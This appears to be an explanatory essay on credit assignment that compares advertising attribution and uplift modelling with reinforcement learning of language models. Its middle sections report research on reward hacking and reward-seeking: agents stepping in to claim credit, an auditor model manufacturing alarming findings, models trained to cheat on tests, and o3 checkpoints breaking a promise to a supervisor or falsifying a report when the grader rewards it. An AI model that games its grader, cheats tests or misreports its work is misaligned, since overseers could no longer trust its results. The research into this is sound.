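Suppose a helper agent decides whether to step in on tasks that other agents are doing. The tasks succeed 90% of the time with or without its help, and it currently steps in on half of them. If its reward is the success of the task, the average push is zero. If its reward counts only successful tasks it worked on, staying out always earns zero, and the average push towards stepping in is

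0.5 × 0.5 × (0.9 − 0) = 0.225

A baseline doesn't help, because the program subtracts the same number whether the helper steps in or not. More exploration doesn't help either, just as the coin tosses didn't help the boot shop. The helper would still learn to step in if each intervention reduced its reward by 0.1. It would learn to step in even if its help lowered the success rate from 90% to 70%, because its average reward would be 0.7 for stepping in and 0 for staying out.

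The recipe in the lecture avoids this fault because it scores the answer itself. The risk is greater for agents whose work is part of a larger process, such as a support agent rewarded for the cases it closed, or one of several agents that share a task. The designer of such an agent's reward has to decide how much reward the agent gets when it does nothing and the problem goes away.

### Learning from records of past behaviour

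The advertising problem can also return when a system is trained on logs, which are records of what an earlier system did. Suppose an old coding agent handled 1,000 easy tasks and 1,000 hard ones. It used a quick fix on 80% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones, and rewrote the code for the rest. Easy tasks succeeded 95% of the time and hard ones 40%, whichever method it used.

| | Quick fix | Rewrite |
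|---|---|---|
| Successes on easy tasks | 760 of 800 | 190 of 200 |
| Successes on hard tasks | 80 of 200 | 320 of 800 |
| All successes | 840 of 1,000 (84%) | 510 of 1,000 (51%) |

The quick fix looks 33 points better, although it has no effect, because task difficulty confounds the comparison. If the log doesn't show which tasks were easy, a new agent trained to imitate the successful records will use the quick fix 62% of the time, up from 50%.

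If the log records the probability with which the old agent chose each action, the comparison can be corrected by dividing each success by that probability. The quick fix then gets 760 / 0.8 + 80 / 0.2 = 1,350 successes out of 2,000 tasks, and the rewrite gets 190 / 0.2 + 320 / 0.8 = 1,350 as well. But if the old agent had used the quick fix on every easy task, the log would contain no data on how well rewrites work on easy tasks.

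Large training runs have a mild version of this problem because they often use attempts from a slightly older copy of the model. They usually correct for it with the ratio of an output's probability under the current model to its probability under the older copy. This is far easier than the correction an advertiser must make when working from last year's auctions, because the two copies are similar and both probabilities are available.

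### One score for a hundred steps

An answer from a language model can contain thousands of choices, but the grader usually gives it one score. If the answer is right, the training program reinforces all of those choices, including unnecessary steps. This resembles a linear attribution rule, which credits every ad on a customer's path.

On average, though, the pushes on detours also cancel out, because a choice that makes no difference is as common among successes as among failures in the same situation. Sharing one score mainly adds noise. Suppose an answer involves 100 yes-or-no choices, one of which raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%, while the other 99 do nothing. After 100 answers, the useful choice will show a difference of about 20 points, but four or five of the useless ones will show one as large, in either direction, by chance. In the next 100 answers, the same useful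 choice will stand out, along with different useless ones.

Training details can turn some of this noise into bias. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that GRPO encourages wrong answers to grow longer, because averaging over an answer's length weakens the penalty on each word of a long wrong answer.

Features of a whole answer can also spread without helping. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the size of this effect from an equation that biologists use for natural selection:

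change in the average trait = covariance of ω and s

Here s measures how much of the trait an answer has, and ω is the answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The equation applies to traits that can be read from the answer itself.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 60% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones have a formal tone. If training raises the share of correct answers to 80% and those two percentages stay the same, the share of formal answers rises from 50% to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56%. Formal answers become more common even though formality had no effect on the score, because whatever made the answers correct also tended to make them formal.

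Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation on a small artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions per prompt. The reward depended only on an action's quality. As the equation predicted, a trait positively correlated with quality became more common during training, and a negatively correlated trait became rarer.

The researchers then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a user's hint, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The share of correct hints varied across runs from 10% to 90%. The researchers then tested the models on 512 questions with wrong hints. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint.

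Unlike the formal tone, copying the hint in this second result really does improve the score of a model that can't do the sum, because the hint is right half the time and guessing among four options is right only 25% of the time. The training measured that effect correctly, but it taught a rule that works only while the hints are good, and the reward did not push the model toward a better one.

### Comparing with what would have happened

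Researchers have reduced the noise of shared scores by comparing the outcome with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. The oldest of these methods deals with teams. Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, studied a group of agents that share one goal. If every agent receives the team's total score, each has to pick out its own small effect from everyone else's successes and mistakes. They instead subtract a counterfactual score:

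difference reward = team's score − team's score without this agent

Suppose three agents search a program for a bug, and the team scores 1 if anyone finds it. Each agent's reward is the team's score minus what the team would have scored without that agent. If only one agent finds the bug, it gets 1 and the others get 0. If two find it, all three get 0, because the team would have succeeded without any one of them. These rewards don't always add up to the team's score, which would disqualify them as an attribution report. But they suit training, because the subtracted score doesn't depend on what the agent did, so anything that raises its own reward also raises the team's score. In Wolpert and Tumer's experiments, agents with rewards of this kind did much better than agents that all received the team's total.

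For the helper agent from the earlier example, the difference reward averages p1 − p0, which is the lift, when the helper steps in and zero when it stays out. Calculating this reward requires an estimate of what the team would have done alone, either by simulating the task or by running it again without the helper.

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) separates an action's effect from luck by improving the baseline. An ordinary baseline uses only information available before the agent acts. Mesnard and colleagues let the baseline also use later information, as long as that information reveals nothing about which action the agent took.

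Suppose an agent's repairs work 90% of the time when the server is up, but the server is down for half of its attempts, and then every repair fails. An ordinary baseline is the average success rate, 0.45, so training penalizes the agent's choices during each outage. A baseline that accounts for outages is 0 when the server is down and 0.9 when it is up, which reduces the variance of the score after the baseline is subtracted from about 0.25 to 0.045. This baseline is appropriate only if the agent's repairs can't cause outages, because otherwise the agent would not be penalized for a bad repair that brought the server down.

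Mesnard and colleagues trained a network to find such information by itself. In one test, an agent can pick up a key, then collects apples worth widely varying amounts, and finally earns a small reward for opening a door if it has the key. The variation in the apple rewards makes the key's effect hard for ordinary methods to detect, but the new baseline could account for that variation, and the agent learned to take the key.

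Language models allow a more direct comparison because a program can return to any point in an answer and have the model continue from there again, which an advertiser can't do with a customer. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) and *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) both use this to measure single steps. Suppose a model is halfway through a proof, and 30% of its continuations from that point succeed. If it writes one more line and 70% then succeed, that line gets a credit of 40 percentage points. If the next line only restates it and the rate stays at 70%, the restatement gets no credit, even if the final answer is correct.

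These estimates are rough and take a lot of computation. With nine continuations before a step and nine after, the standard error of the difference is up to 24 percentage points. They are still better than the usual alternative, a second network that predicts the probability of success. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that this network was barely better than chance at comparing alternative steps. On two sets of maths problems, their method did better than PPO, the standard algorithm that uses such a network, with up to nine times fewer updates and up to three times less computing time.

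Setlur and colleagues added that the continuations can come from a different model than the one being trained. A very strong model can recover from almost any mistake, and a very weak one fails wherever it starts, so most steps seem to make no difference for either. With a model of suitable intermediate strength, rewarding progress used training examples five to six times as efficiently as rewarding only the final answer, and raised accuracy by more than 6%.

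*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) avoids the extra continuations. When several attempts at a task pass through the same state, such as the same page of a web shop, the method compares what the agent did next in each. It improved on GRPO by more than 12% on a set of simulated household tasks and by more than 9% in a simulated shop. The comparison is less controlled than one made by restarting from a single point, because two attempts may reach the same page with different histories. If the agent remembers its history, that history can affect both its next click and its chance of success.

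### When the grader's verdict departs from the result

All of these methods take the score as given. Suppose a model can answer a question plainly or confidently. Plain answers are right 60% of the time, and the grader passes 60% of them. Confident answers are right only 50% of the time, but the grader passes 80% of them. Training will push the model towards confident answers in proportion to their 20-point advantage in pass rate, even though they are right less often. Restarting from intermediate steps would only show more precisely which sentences make the grader more likely to pass an answer.

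This differs from the fault in advertising because the confident tone does cause the higher score. A randomised comparison of scores therefore confirms the effect. An experiment would have to measure correct answers to reveal the mistake.

Rosu and Wang (2026) report such a failure in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a language model as an auditor, to question other models and uncover bad behaviour. They first tried rewarding it for how concerning its findings looked, then for results on models in which they had planted a hidden behaviour. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established.

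It helped to have a judge compare two investigations of the same model in the same scenario, instead of scoring each separately, and to use models with nothing planted in them for half of the training. The harmless models serve as a holdout because they show how often the auditor raises false alarms. Without them, an auditor that always raised the alarm would look excellent. With both changes, the auditor scored 99.6 on a measure of avoiding false alarms and 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model.

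### Do models learn to please the grader?

Unlike a bidding algorithm that earns credit for sales, which has no concept of an attribution rule, a language model has been trained on text about graders and training. It could therefore learn to infer what the grader rewards and do that, which is a more general strategy than adopting a confident tone. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that aims to help users and one that aims to please the grader behave identically whenever the grader rewards helping users.

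Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy read that the grader prefers one style of code and that users prefer another. The other copy read the reverse. Both then did ordinary coding tasks, and the researchers calculated

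grader gap = how often the first copy uses the first style − how often the second copy does

A positive gap means the model tends to follow the grader. The two preferences need to conflict because a model that learns only that graders like a style may assume that users like it too. This inference ruined the measurement in early trials that named a single authority.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement run that included no safety training. It tested 36 versions of each checkpoint, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Across 14 sets of tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during the run. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints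 weren't simply better at absorbing documents. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but the results were mixed on the other two.

They then repeated the experiment with honesty in place of coding style. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but later turns out to need it to finish its task.

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
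| Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

In each case the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so the large difference comes mainly from it becoming more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report.

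To check the method, the researchers also applied it to models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for a cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 33 for the original. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points in the original to 15 in the cheating version.

The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement training, and did not find the effect. The results may differ because the o3 run was longer or more varied, or because the invented documents worked less well on Olmo.

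*Physics of RL*, an essay that uses a simple mathematical model, proposes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. For example, suppose a model starts out 1,000 times as likely to use a narrow trick as to reason about the grader, and each successful round multiplies the weight of the strategy used by 1.1. If the model trains for 100 rounds on one kind of task, both strategies gain equally and the trick keeps its lead. If the 100 rounds are split evenly among ten kinds of task, each with its own trick, each trick gains from only ten rounds and grows by a factor of 2.6, while reasoning about the grader gains from all 100 and grows by a factor of nearly 14,000, which is enough to overtake the tricks.

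*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general theory called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and they verified it on several training set-ups and models. They aim to find the pressures that make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the cause.

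Neither Højmark and colleagues nor van der Weij and colleagues tested attribution. Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed its grader liked, but not whether the reward counted outcomes that would have happened without the model. If the grader scored the whole result, a model could follow it closely and still do no harm of the advertising kind. Under a credited reward, intervening in tasks that would have succeeded anyway would also work almost everywhere, so the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* about varied training might apply to that strategy too. Establishing this would require an experiment with such a reward.

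## How can a system be trained on causal effects?

Prediction models usually learn from labelled examples. A model that predicts purchases can be trained on records of whether each person bought something, but no record shows an ad's lift for a single customer, because the customer lives through a given week only once, with the ad or without it. *A Practically Competitive and Provably Consistent Algorithm for Uplift Modeling* (2017) therefore describes the data for this task as unlabelled. A language model, by contrast, can attempt the same problem 64 times, and its training program can compare the attempts.

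The labels must therefore come from comparing groups of similar people in a randomised experiment. A model trained on such comparisons is called an uplift model. Medical researchers train similar models to predict which patients a treatment will help. *A unified survey of treatment effect heterogeneity modelling and uplift modelling* (2020) describes both kinds of model in terms of potential outcomes.

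### Two ways to learn lift

The simplest method trains two ordinary models, one on people who could see the ad and one on the holdout. Each predicts the probability of a purchase from x, the facts the company has about a person. The predicted lift is the difference, as *The Big Three* (2020) explains:

predicted lift(x) = predicted p1(x) − predicted p0(x)

This method needs no special software, but *Uplift Modeling with Multiple Treatments and General Response Types* (2017) warns that, though correct in principle, it doesn't always perform well in practice. One reason is that each model is trained to predict purchases, and the facts that best predict purchases may be of little use for predicting lift.

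Suppose past customers of the boot shop buy 5% of the time without an ad and other people buy 1% of the time. The ad adds 0.8 percentage points among people on phones, who make up half of each group, and nothing among people on laptops. If each model can divide people into only two groups, both models will separate past customers from everyone else, because past purchases predict who buys far better than device type does. The predicted lift is then 0.4 points for everyone, and the shop never learns that the ad works only on phones. Real models can make many more divisions, but most of these still reflect differences in how often people buy without the ad.

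The second method changes the outcome so that a single model can predict lift directly. Let y be 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise, and let e be the share of people assigned to the treatment group. The new outcome, z, is

z = y / e for people in the treatment group

z = −y / (1 − e) for people in the holdout

Among people with the same x, the average of z is

e × p1 / e − (1 − e) × p0 / (1 − e) = p1 − p0

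When the treatment and holdout groups are the same size, the outcome z can be defined as +2 for a purchase in the treatment group, −2 for a purchase in the holdout, and 0 for no purchase. If 24 of 1,000 people buy with the ad and 20 of 1,000 buy without it, the average of z is (48 − 40) / 2,000, or 0.4 percentage points. This equals the lift, which is the difference between purchase rates of 2.4% and 2.0%. Any program that predicts averages will therefore learn lift if it trains on z. *Response Transformation and Profit Decomposition for Revenue Uplift Modeling* (2019) recommends transformations for this reason.

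In the phone example, the average of z is 0.8 points on phones and zero on laptops, but 0.4 points for both past customers and others. Given enough data, a model that can split people only once will now split them by device. Detecting the difference between devices with 80% power would take about 63,000 people.

Small holdouts make the labels noisier. If only 10% of people are in the holdout, each purchase there counts as −10. Among 2,000 similar people, one more holdout purchase would lower the estimated lift by 0.5 points, which is more than the whole effect in the example. With equal groups, it would lower the estimate by 0.1 points.

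Neither method removes confounding by itself. *Augmenting Limited and Biased RCTs through Pseudo-Sample Matching-Based Observational Data Fusion Method* (2025) notes that uplift methods typically assume randomised data, and that their assumptions are often unstated. An uplift model trained on records of past targeting would still count keenness to buy as lift.

Testing an uplift model also requires a holdout. The usual test ranks people by predicted lift and plots the measured gain from treating the top 10%, the top 20% and so on, which gives a Qini curve. The curve depends only on the ranking, so doubling every prediction would leave it unchanged, but would double the bids of a system that used those predictions to buy ads.

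### Randomised bids, lift predictions and credit in one system

The lift-based bidder in the Yahoo test learned from records in which past targeting had determined who saw the ads. Lewis and Wong propose a bidder that creates its own randomised data. For each auction, it calculates a bid, randomly submits or withholds it, and records the bid either way.

A bid may lose to a rival, so the bidder divides the difference in purchases by the difference in ads seen, as in an intention-to-treat analysis. The random decision whether to bid is an instrumental variable, meaning that it changes how many ads people see and affects their purchases only through those ads.

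Lewis and Wong prefer to randomise each bid because, when the bidder assigns whole users to groups, only the first ad is fully comparable, as with ghost ads. A new random choice at each auction avoids this problem and helps the bidder tell whether a type of ad works well or merely reaches people who are easy to persuade. But a user who passes through hundreds of auctions before buying will see close to the average number of ads, which leaves little variation to learn from.

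Timing can also bias the model's estimates. Many systems stop showing an ad to people who have bought the product. Buyers then see fewer ads than other people in daily totals, so the ads seem to prevent purchases. Lewis and Wong's model avoids this by tracking time continuously and using only the ads shown before each moment.

It also spreads each ad's effect over time. If the effect halves every day, half of the additional purchases come on the first day, a quarter on the second and an eighth on the third. The bidder adds up the whole effect to set its bid.

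The same model assigns credit after a purchase, using Lewis and Wong's incrementality share. Suppose a woman sees one ad on Monday and another on Wednesday, then buys boots on Wednesday. Each ad adds a total of four purchases per 1,000 people, and the baseline is two per 1,000 each day.

| Source | Expected purchases on Wednesday, per 1,000 people | Credit for her purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.0 | 44% |
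| Monday's ad | 0.5 | 11% |
| Wednesday's ad | 2.0 | 44% |

For 1,000 people with this history, the model predicts 4.5 purchases that day and credits the ads with 2.5 of them, which is the number the ads cause if the model is right. Each purchase therefore counts as 0.56 of a conversion. An advertiser that can't change its buying software can send it these partial credits instead of full conversions. Lewis and Wong still prefer to build lift into the bidder, because the company that runs the bidder knows more about the auctions.

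The estimates will be noisy at first, so the system starts from a correlational model and moves away from it only as far as the randomised data justify. In a simulation, its estimates stayed close to the correlational ones with 4,000 observations and approached the causal ones with 400,000. Starting from the correlational model keeps bids stable, but in advertising that model's estimates are often far too high, so a new bidder could overpay for a long time.

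To keep learning, the bidder fits 10 or 20 versions of its model to differently weighted data and picks one at random for each bid. The versions' predictions differ most where the evidence is weakest, so the bids vary most there. If the bidder would win nearly every auction anyway, it must sometimes bid zero, or it will have no recent data on p0.

Lewis and Wong report no results from live campaigns. They suggest replacing profit with a less noisy outcome, such as website visits, and converting the result back to profit. But ads can increase visits without increasing profit much. In eBay's experiment, ads brought many additional clicks and almost no additional sales.

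### Learning from other advertisers' experiments

Few advertisers control their own bidder or run enough experiments to train one. In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2026) pool experiments from many advertisers and treat each experiment as one training example. The label is the measured effect, and the inputs describe the campaign. The trained model can predict the effect of a campaign that had no holdout.

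The data come from 998 experiments that US advertisers ran on Meta's platforms between November 2019 and March 2020. Many of the experiments measured several outcomes, such as page views and purchases, which gives 2,226 examples. The model predicts incremental conversions per dollar using a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Moakler works at Meta. Gordon and Zettelmeyer previously worked part-time for Facebook and now hold posts at both Amazon and Northwestern University.

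Some inputs are known before a campaign starts, such as its target audience and the advertiser's industry. Others are known only afterwards, including the treatment group's conversion rate, the share of people who saw the ad and the number of last-click conversions.

The model can use last-click conversions as an input because each experiment has already measured the effect by random assignment. An input only has to vary with that effect from one campaign to another, whether or not the reason is causal. In a model of individual users, controlling for clicks would ruin the comparison, because people in the holdout had no ad to click. On average, last-click conversions were 1.2 times the incremental ones in e-commerce, 1.5 times in retail and 2.0 times in travel. A count of 300 would therefore suggest about 250 incremental conversions in e-commerce, 200 in retail and 150 in travel.

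The table shows how well different inputs predicted the effects of campaigns outside the training data. R² is the share of the variation in effects between campaigns that the predictions explain. A value of zero means the predictions are no better than guessing the average every time.

| Prediction based on | R² |
|---|---|
| Last-click conversions, taken at face value | 0.19 |
| Facts known before the campaign | 0.35 |
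| The same facts and the treatment group's conversion rate | 0.46 |
| Those inputs and last-click conversions within seven days | 0.85 |
| All inputs | 0.88 |

Last-click conversions are the most useful addition to the model, although they are a poor measure on their own. They rank campaigns nearly correctly (rank correlation 0.89) but overstate the campaigns' effects by a third on average. The overstatement varies by industry, and the model learns to correct for it.

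Gordon and colleagues suggest that clicks are informative on social media because people go there to browse. Someone who stops scrolling, clicks an ad and buys the product may well have been persuaded by the ad. People who click a search ad were often already looking for the product, so these results may not apply to search ads.

The advantage is smaller when the goal is to decide which campaigns to keep, since many errors in an estimate don't change the decision. Gordon and colleagues imagined a manager who keeps a campaign if its incremental conversions per dollar exceed a threshold. The model's decisions differed from those based on experiments in 8–12% of campaigns, compared with 12–20% for last click. The mistakes with last click were mostly keeping bad campaigns, while the model's mistakes were more evenly divided between keeping bad campaigns and dropping good ones.

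The model did worse on campaigns unlike those it had trained on.

| Campaigns to predict | R² with similar campaigns in training | R² without them |
|---|---|---|
| New advertisers | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| E-commerce | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Retail | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Travel | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Campaigns from 2020, predicted from 2019 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Small advertisers | 0.86 | 0.30 |

The result for small advertisers is uncertain because it is based on only 55 examples. The result for 2020 is more worrying than it looks because the data cover only four months. The model lost a quarter of its accuracy when it used November and December to predict just the next two months. Holiday shopping may explain part of the loss, but a platform would have to deal with such changes every year.

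Training also takes many experiments. R² was 0.37 with 50 experiments, 0.72 with 400 and 0.81 with 1,600, so the method suits large platforms better than single advertisers. Some of the measured accuracy could be artificial, because the treatment group's conversions affect both an input and the label. If the group buys more by chance, both go up. Gordon and colleagues expect this to matter little because the median experiment included 7.4 million people.

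### How TikTok corrects its daily reports

TikTok advertises on other companies' platforms to attract new users. Its staff describe a system for correcting the credit those ads receive in *Attributed, But Not Incremental*, published in June 2026. The basic quantity is the share of credited users who would have joined anyway:

non-incremental share = 1 − incremental users / credited users

If attribution credits an advertising channel with 1,000 new users and an experiment shows that it added 300, the non-incremental share is 70%. Multiplying the credited figure by the remaining 30% gives the corrected figure.

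Experiments cover only some channels and dates, so a model has to estimate the share on other days. TikTok first discards unreliable experiments, such as those in which someone changed the settings midway. It also adjusts for people who joined sooner because of an ad but would have joined later anyway.

The model then learns to predict the experimental lift for each channel and day from three kinds of input:

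- signs of how many people would be joining without ads
- the calendar, including weekdays, holidays and seasons
- the state of the channel, such as how heavily the ads are running

The first kind must not respond directly to changes in advertising. If TikTok used total new users as its sign of natural growth, a successful campaign would raise that number, and the model could count the campaign's effect as growth that would have happened anyway. The model is a fairly simple regression that limits the influence of extreme results. Its predicted lift goes into the formula above, which gives a non-incremental share for every channel and day.

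The last step divides each channel's non-incremental users among its campaigns in proportion to scores from a second model, which estimates how likely each campaign is to attract people who would have joined anyway. No campaign can lose more users than it was credited with. For example, if 700 of a channel's 1,000 credited users are non-incremental and the scores divide them 80%, 10% and 10%, the three campaigns' shares are 560, 70 and 70 users before this limit is applied.

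| Campaign | Credited users | Initial deduction | Final deduction | Corrected users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 560 | 500 | 0 |
| B | 300 | 70 | 100 | 200 |
| C | 200 | 70 | 100 | 100 |

Campaign A can lose only 500 users, so the other 60 are deducted from B and C. The total still matches the experiment's 300 incremental users, but no experiment has shown that campaign A added none. TikTok's staff say these figures are allocations, not separate causal estimates, and a manager who cut campaign A would be relying on the scores.

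The system was tested on 18 rounds of experiments in up to eight markets, with each prediction using only earlier experiments. It reduced the error in the channel totals by 91% compared with uncorrected attribution, while a model that scored individual devices without using the experiments in this way reduced it by 69%. The middle half of the system's errors ranged from 8% too low to 7% too high, compared with 38% too low to 44% too high for the device model.

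This is strong evidence for the channel totals, although TikTok tested its own system and kept the size of the original errors confidential. It is much weaker evidence for the campaign figures, which the researchers checked only by changing a policy in one channel and confirming that the corrected figures for other channels stayed fairly stable. The non-incremental share later fell by 15 points, but this adds little evidence because there was no control group.

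### What Meta and Amazon use

In 2025, Meta introduced Incremental Attribution, a setting that uses experiments to guide ad delivery. According to AdExchanger's *Meta Hones Its AI-Based Campaign Steering For Brands That Share More Data*, Meta trained the system on thousands of past campaigns, so an advertiser can turn it on without withholding ads from anyone. Gordon and colleagues say its approach is similar to theirs.

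Meta told AdExchanger that advertisers who tried the setting got 46% more incremental conversions on average than those who kept their usual campaigns. Search Engine Land's *Meta expands ad attribution tools to boost campaign performance* had earlier reported an average improvement of 20%. Meta sells the ads, so it benefits when advertisers believe such figures.

Haus, a company that sells advertising experiments, reports a less favourable result. In its tests against standard settings, Incremental Attribution had a success rate of 43%, although the sample was small. If success means beating the standard setting, Incremental Attribution did worse more often than it did better. The two results could both be true if a few advertisers gained a great deal. Haus also has a commercial interest, since a setting that replaced experiments would reduce demand for its service. However, it recommends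 that advertisers test Incremental Attribution and expects the setting to improve.

Amazon has a larger supply of training data. Lewis and colleagues, who developed its multi-touch attribution system, describe a database of hundreds of thousands of randomised experiments. Amazon chooses which campaigns to test so that the sample represents its advertisers and products. The system then learns how to combine several attribution rules to predict the experimental results. In a simple version with two rules,

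predicted incremental conversions = β × last-touch credit + α × model credit

where the experiments determine β and α. In their example, β is 0.6 and α is 0.4. A customer sees a brand ad, then a product ad, and makes a purchase. Last touch gives the product ad all the credit, while a machine-learning model gives it 0.7 and the brand ad 0.3. The combined credit is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88 for the product ad and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 for the brand ad.

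As at TikTok, the experiments measure whole campaigns, so they can't confirm how the system divides credit for one customer. Amazon also converts the credits into shares that add up to 100%. Suppose an advertiser spends $1,000 on each of two campaigns, which add $2,000 and $6,000 of sales. The shares are 25% and 75%. If the campaigns had added $200 and $600, the advertiser would have lost money on both, but the shares would be the same. The shares can therefore help an advertiser divide a budget between campaigns, but not decide how large the budget should be.

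Amazon trains the optimisation software in its ad products on the credits before they are converted to shares. Lewis and colleagues give no figures for how accurate the credits are or how much the software improved. Amazon, like Meta, also profits from the ads it measures.

### What experiments cost

All these systems need someone to keep withholding ads from some people, which advertisers often see as giving up sales. Attributed credit exaggerates the cost. Suppose the boot shop's ad costs 10 cents per person and raises the purchase rate from 1.6% to 2.0%. Withholding it from 10,000 people loses 40 sales, worth $1,600 in profit, and saves $1,000 in advertising, so the holdout costs $600. A report that credits the ad with every sale would show a loss of 200 sales and put the cost at $7,000. If the ad costs 50 cents per person, as in the original example, the holdout saves the shop $3,400.

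Holdouts are costly when ads work well, and the cost grows with the number of campaigns tested. For this reason, Lewis and colleagues rejected putting half of all customers in holdouts. Gordon and colleagues suggest that platforms could run small experiments continuously in the background, without involving advertisers. That would avoid training only on data from companies that chose to run tests, but advertisers would be paying for experiments they didn't know about.

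A platform has to keep updating even a good model, because the relationship between credit and effect changes. In the 2019–20 data, seven-day last-click counts were a third too high on average, while Haus says that Meta's seven-day click reports are 15% too low. The advertisers and outcomes differ, so the gap doesn't measure change over time, but it shows that a correction from one setting can increase the error in another. Dividing Meta's reported counts by 1.33, the average correction for the 2019–20 data, would turn a 15% underestimate into a 36% one.

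### When predicted lift becomes the new target

A system trained on predicted lift learns to maximize the prediction, which can differ from the true lift. Noise alone creates a gap. Suppose an advertiser divides its customers into 1,000 groups, each with a true lift of 0.2 points, and estimates each group's lift with a standard error of 0.3. The 100 groups with the highest estimates will have an average estimated lift of about 0.73 points. If a bidder buys ads only for those groups, the predicted increase in sales will be more than three times the actual increase. This is the regressional effect that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, with predicted lift as the proxy. Because of this effect, a simple outcome model can sometimes be better for choosing whom to target than an uplift model trained on too little data.

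More data will shrink that error, but a bidder can also change the relationship that its reward depends on. Gordon and colleagues' method assumes that the link between a campaign's inputs and its effect is the same in new campaigns as in the experiments. That assumption is reasonable when the model only measures campaigns that someone else has designed, but less safe when a bidder trains on the model's predictions.

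Suppose a model has learned that each last-click conversion in travel represents half an incremental one. A bidder rewarded for predicted lift targets people who are already about to book a trip and are likely to click an ad first. It gains 200 last-click conversions and a reward of 100, but adds no bookings. The prediction was right on average for the old campaigns, but the bidder has made the new ones different. To correct the model, the platform needs to run new holdouts in the bidder's current campaigns and add the results to the training data before the bidder moves further from the old campaigns.

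## How can an experiment check what a system has learned to pursue?

A holdout experiment shows whether an ad works on the people a system chose to show it to, but not whether the system chose the right people. Suppose the boot shop can afford to advertise to 100,000 out of 200,000 people, and a holdout among the 100,000 its system picked finds a lift of 0.4 points, or 400 additional sales. The ad works, but if the lift among the other 100,000 would have been 0.9 points, the shop would have made 500 more sales by advertising to them instead. The experiment can't reveal this, because it never showed the ad to anyone the system had rejected.

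Fernández-Loría and Provost judge a policy by its "regret", the gap (500 sales in this example) between the best available outcome and the one the policy produces. A policy can have high regret because its data are noisy or out of date, or because its reward measures the wrong thing. To tell these causes apart, an experimenter needs to test the policy where the action that earns the most credit differs from the one that has the largest effect, and see which it tends to choose.

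### Comparing whole policies

The most direct test compares a policy trained on credit with one trained on effects:

1. Randomly divide users or regions into three groups.
2. Let the credit-trained policy buy ads for the first group and the effect-trained policy buy ads for the second, with equal budgets. Show the third group no ads.
3. Count every sale in each group, including sales to people who never saw an ad.
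4. Separately, record how many sales the usual attribution rule credits to each policy.

The table shows a possible result with four million users in each group.

| | No ads | Credit-trained policy | Effect-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sales | 40,000 | 42,000 | 42,800 |
| Incremental sales | – | 2,000 | 2,800 |
| Credited sales | – | 12,000 | 7,000 |

The credit-trained policy earned more credit but caused fewer sales, so it is good at what its reward measured. If it had done worse on both measures, a weak model would be the likelier explanation. A tie in total sales would be harder to interpret, because a policy that pursues credit can still do well in a market where the actions that earn credit also happen to cause sales.

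Credited sales alone can't show which of two automated bidders is better, because the result depends on the attribution rule. In *Attribution Modeling Increases Efficiency of Bidding in Display Advertising* (2017), Diemert, Meynet and colleagues replayed past auctions at the advertising company Criteo to compare a new bidder with the usual one. They scored each bidder by the value of its credited conversions minus the cost of its ads. The new bidder scored 12% higher than the usual one under their own attribution rule and 14% lower under last-click attribution.

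Counting all sales takes many more users. In the example, the ads raise sales by 5% under one policy and 7% under the other, from a baseline purchase rate of 1%. The policies' purchase rates differ by only 0.02 percentage points, so detecting the difference requires about 3.9 million users per group, by the sample-size formula given earlier. Showing that the first policy has any effect requires only 620,000 per group.

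An experimenter who can run both policies in the background for every user can reduce the number of users needed by comparing only those for whom the policies would decide differently. If the policies would make the same decision for four fifths of users, the whole difference comes from the other fifth, among whom it is 0.1 points. Assuming the same baseline for those users, the test needs about 155,000 of them per group, which means screening about 780,000 per group. As with ghost ads, only the first decision on which the policies differ is fully comparable, because each policy then creates its own history with the user.

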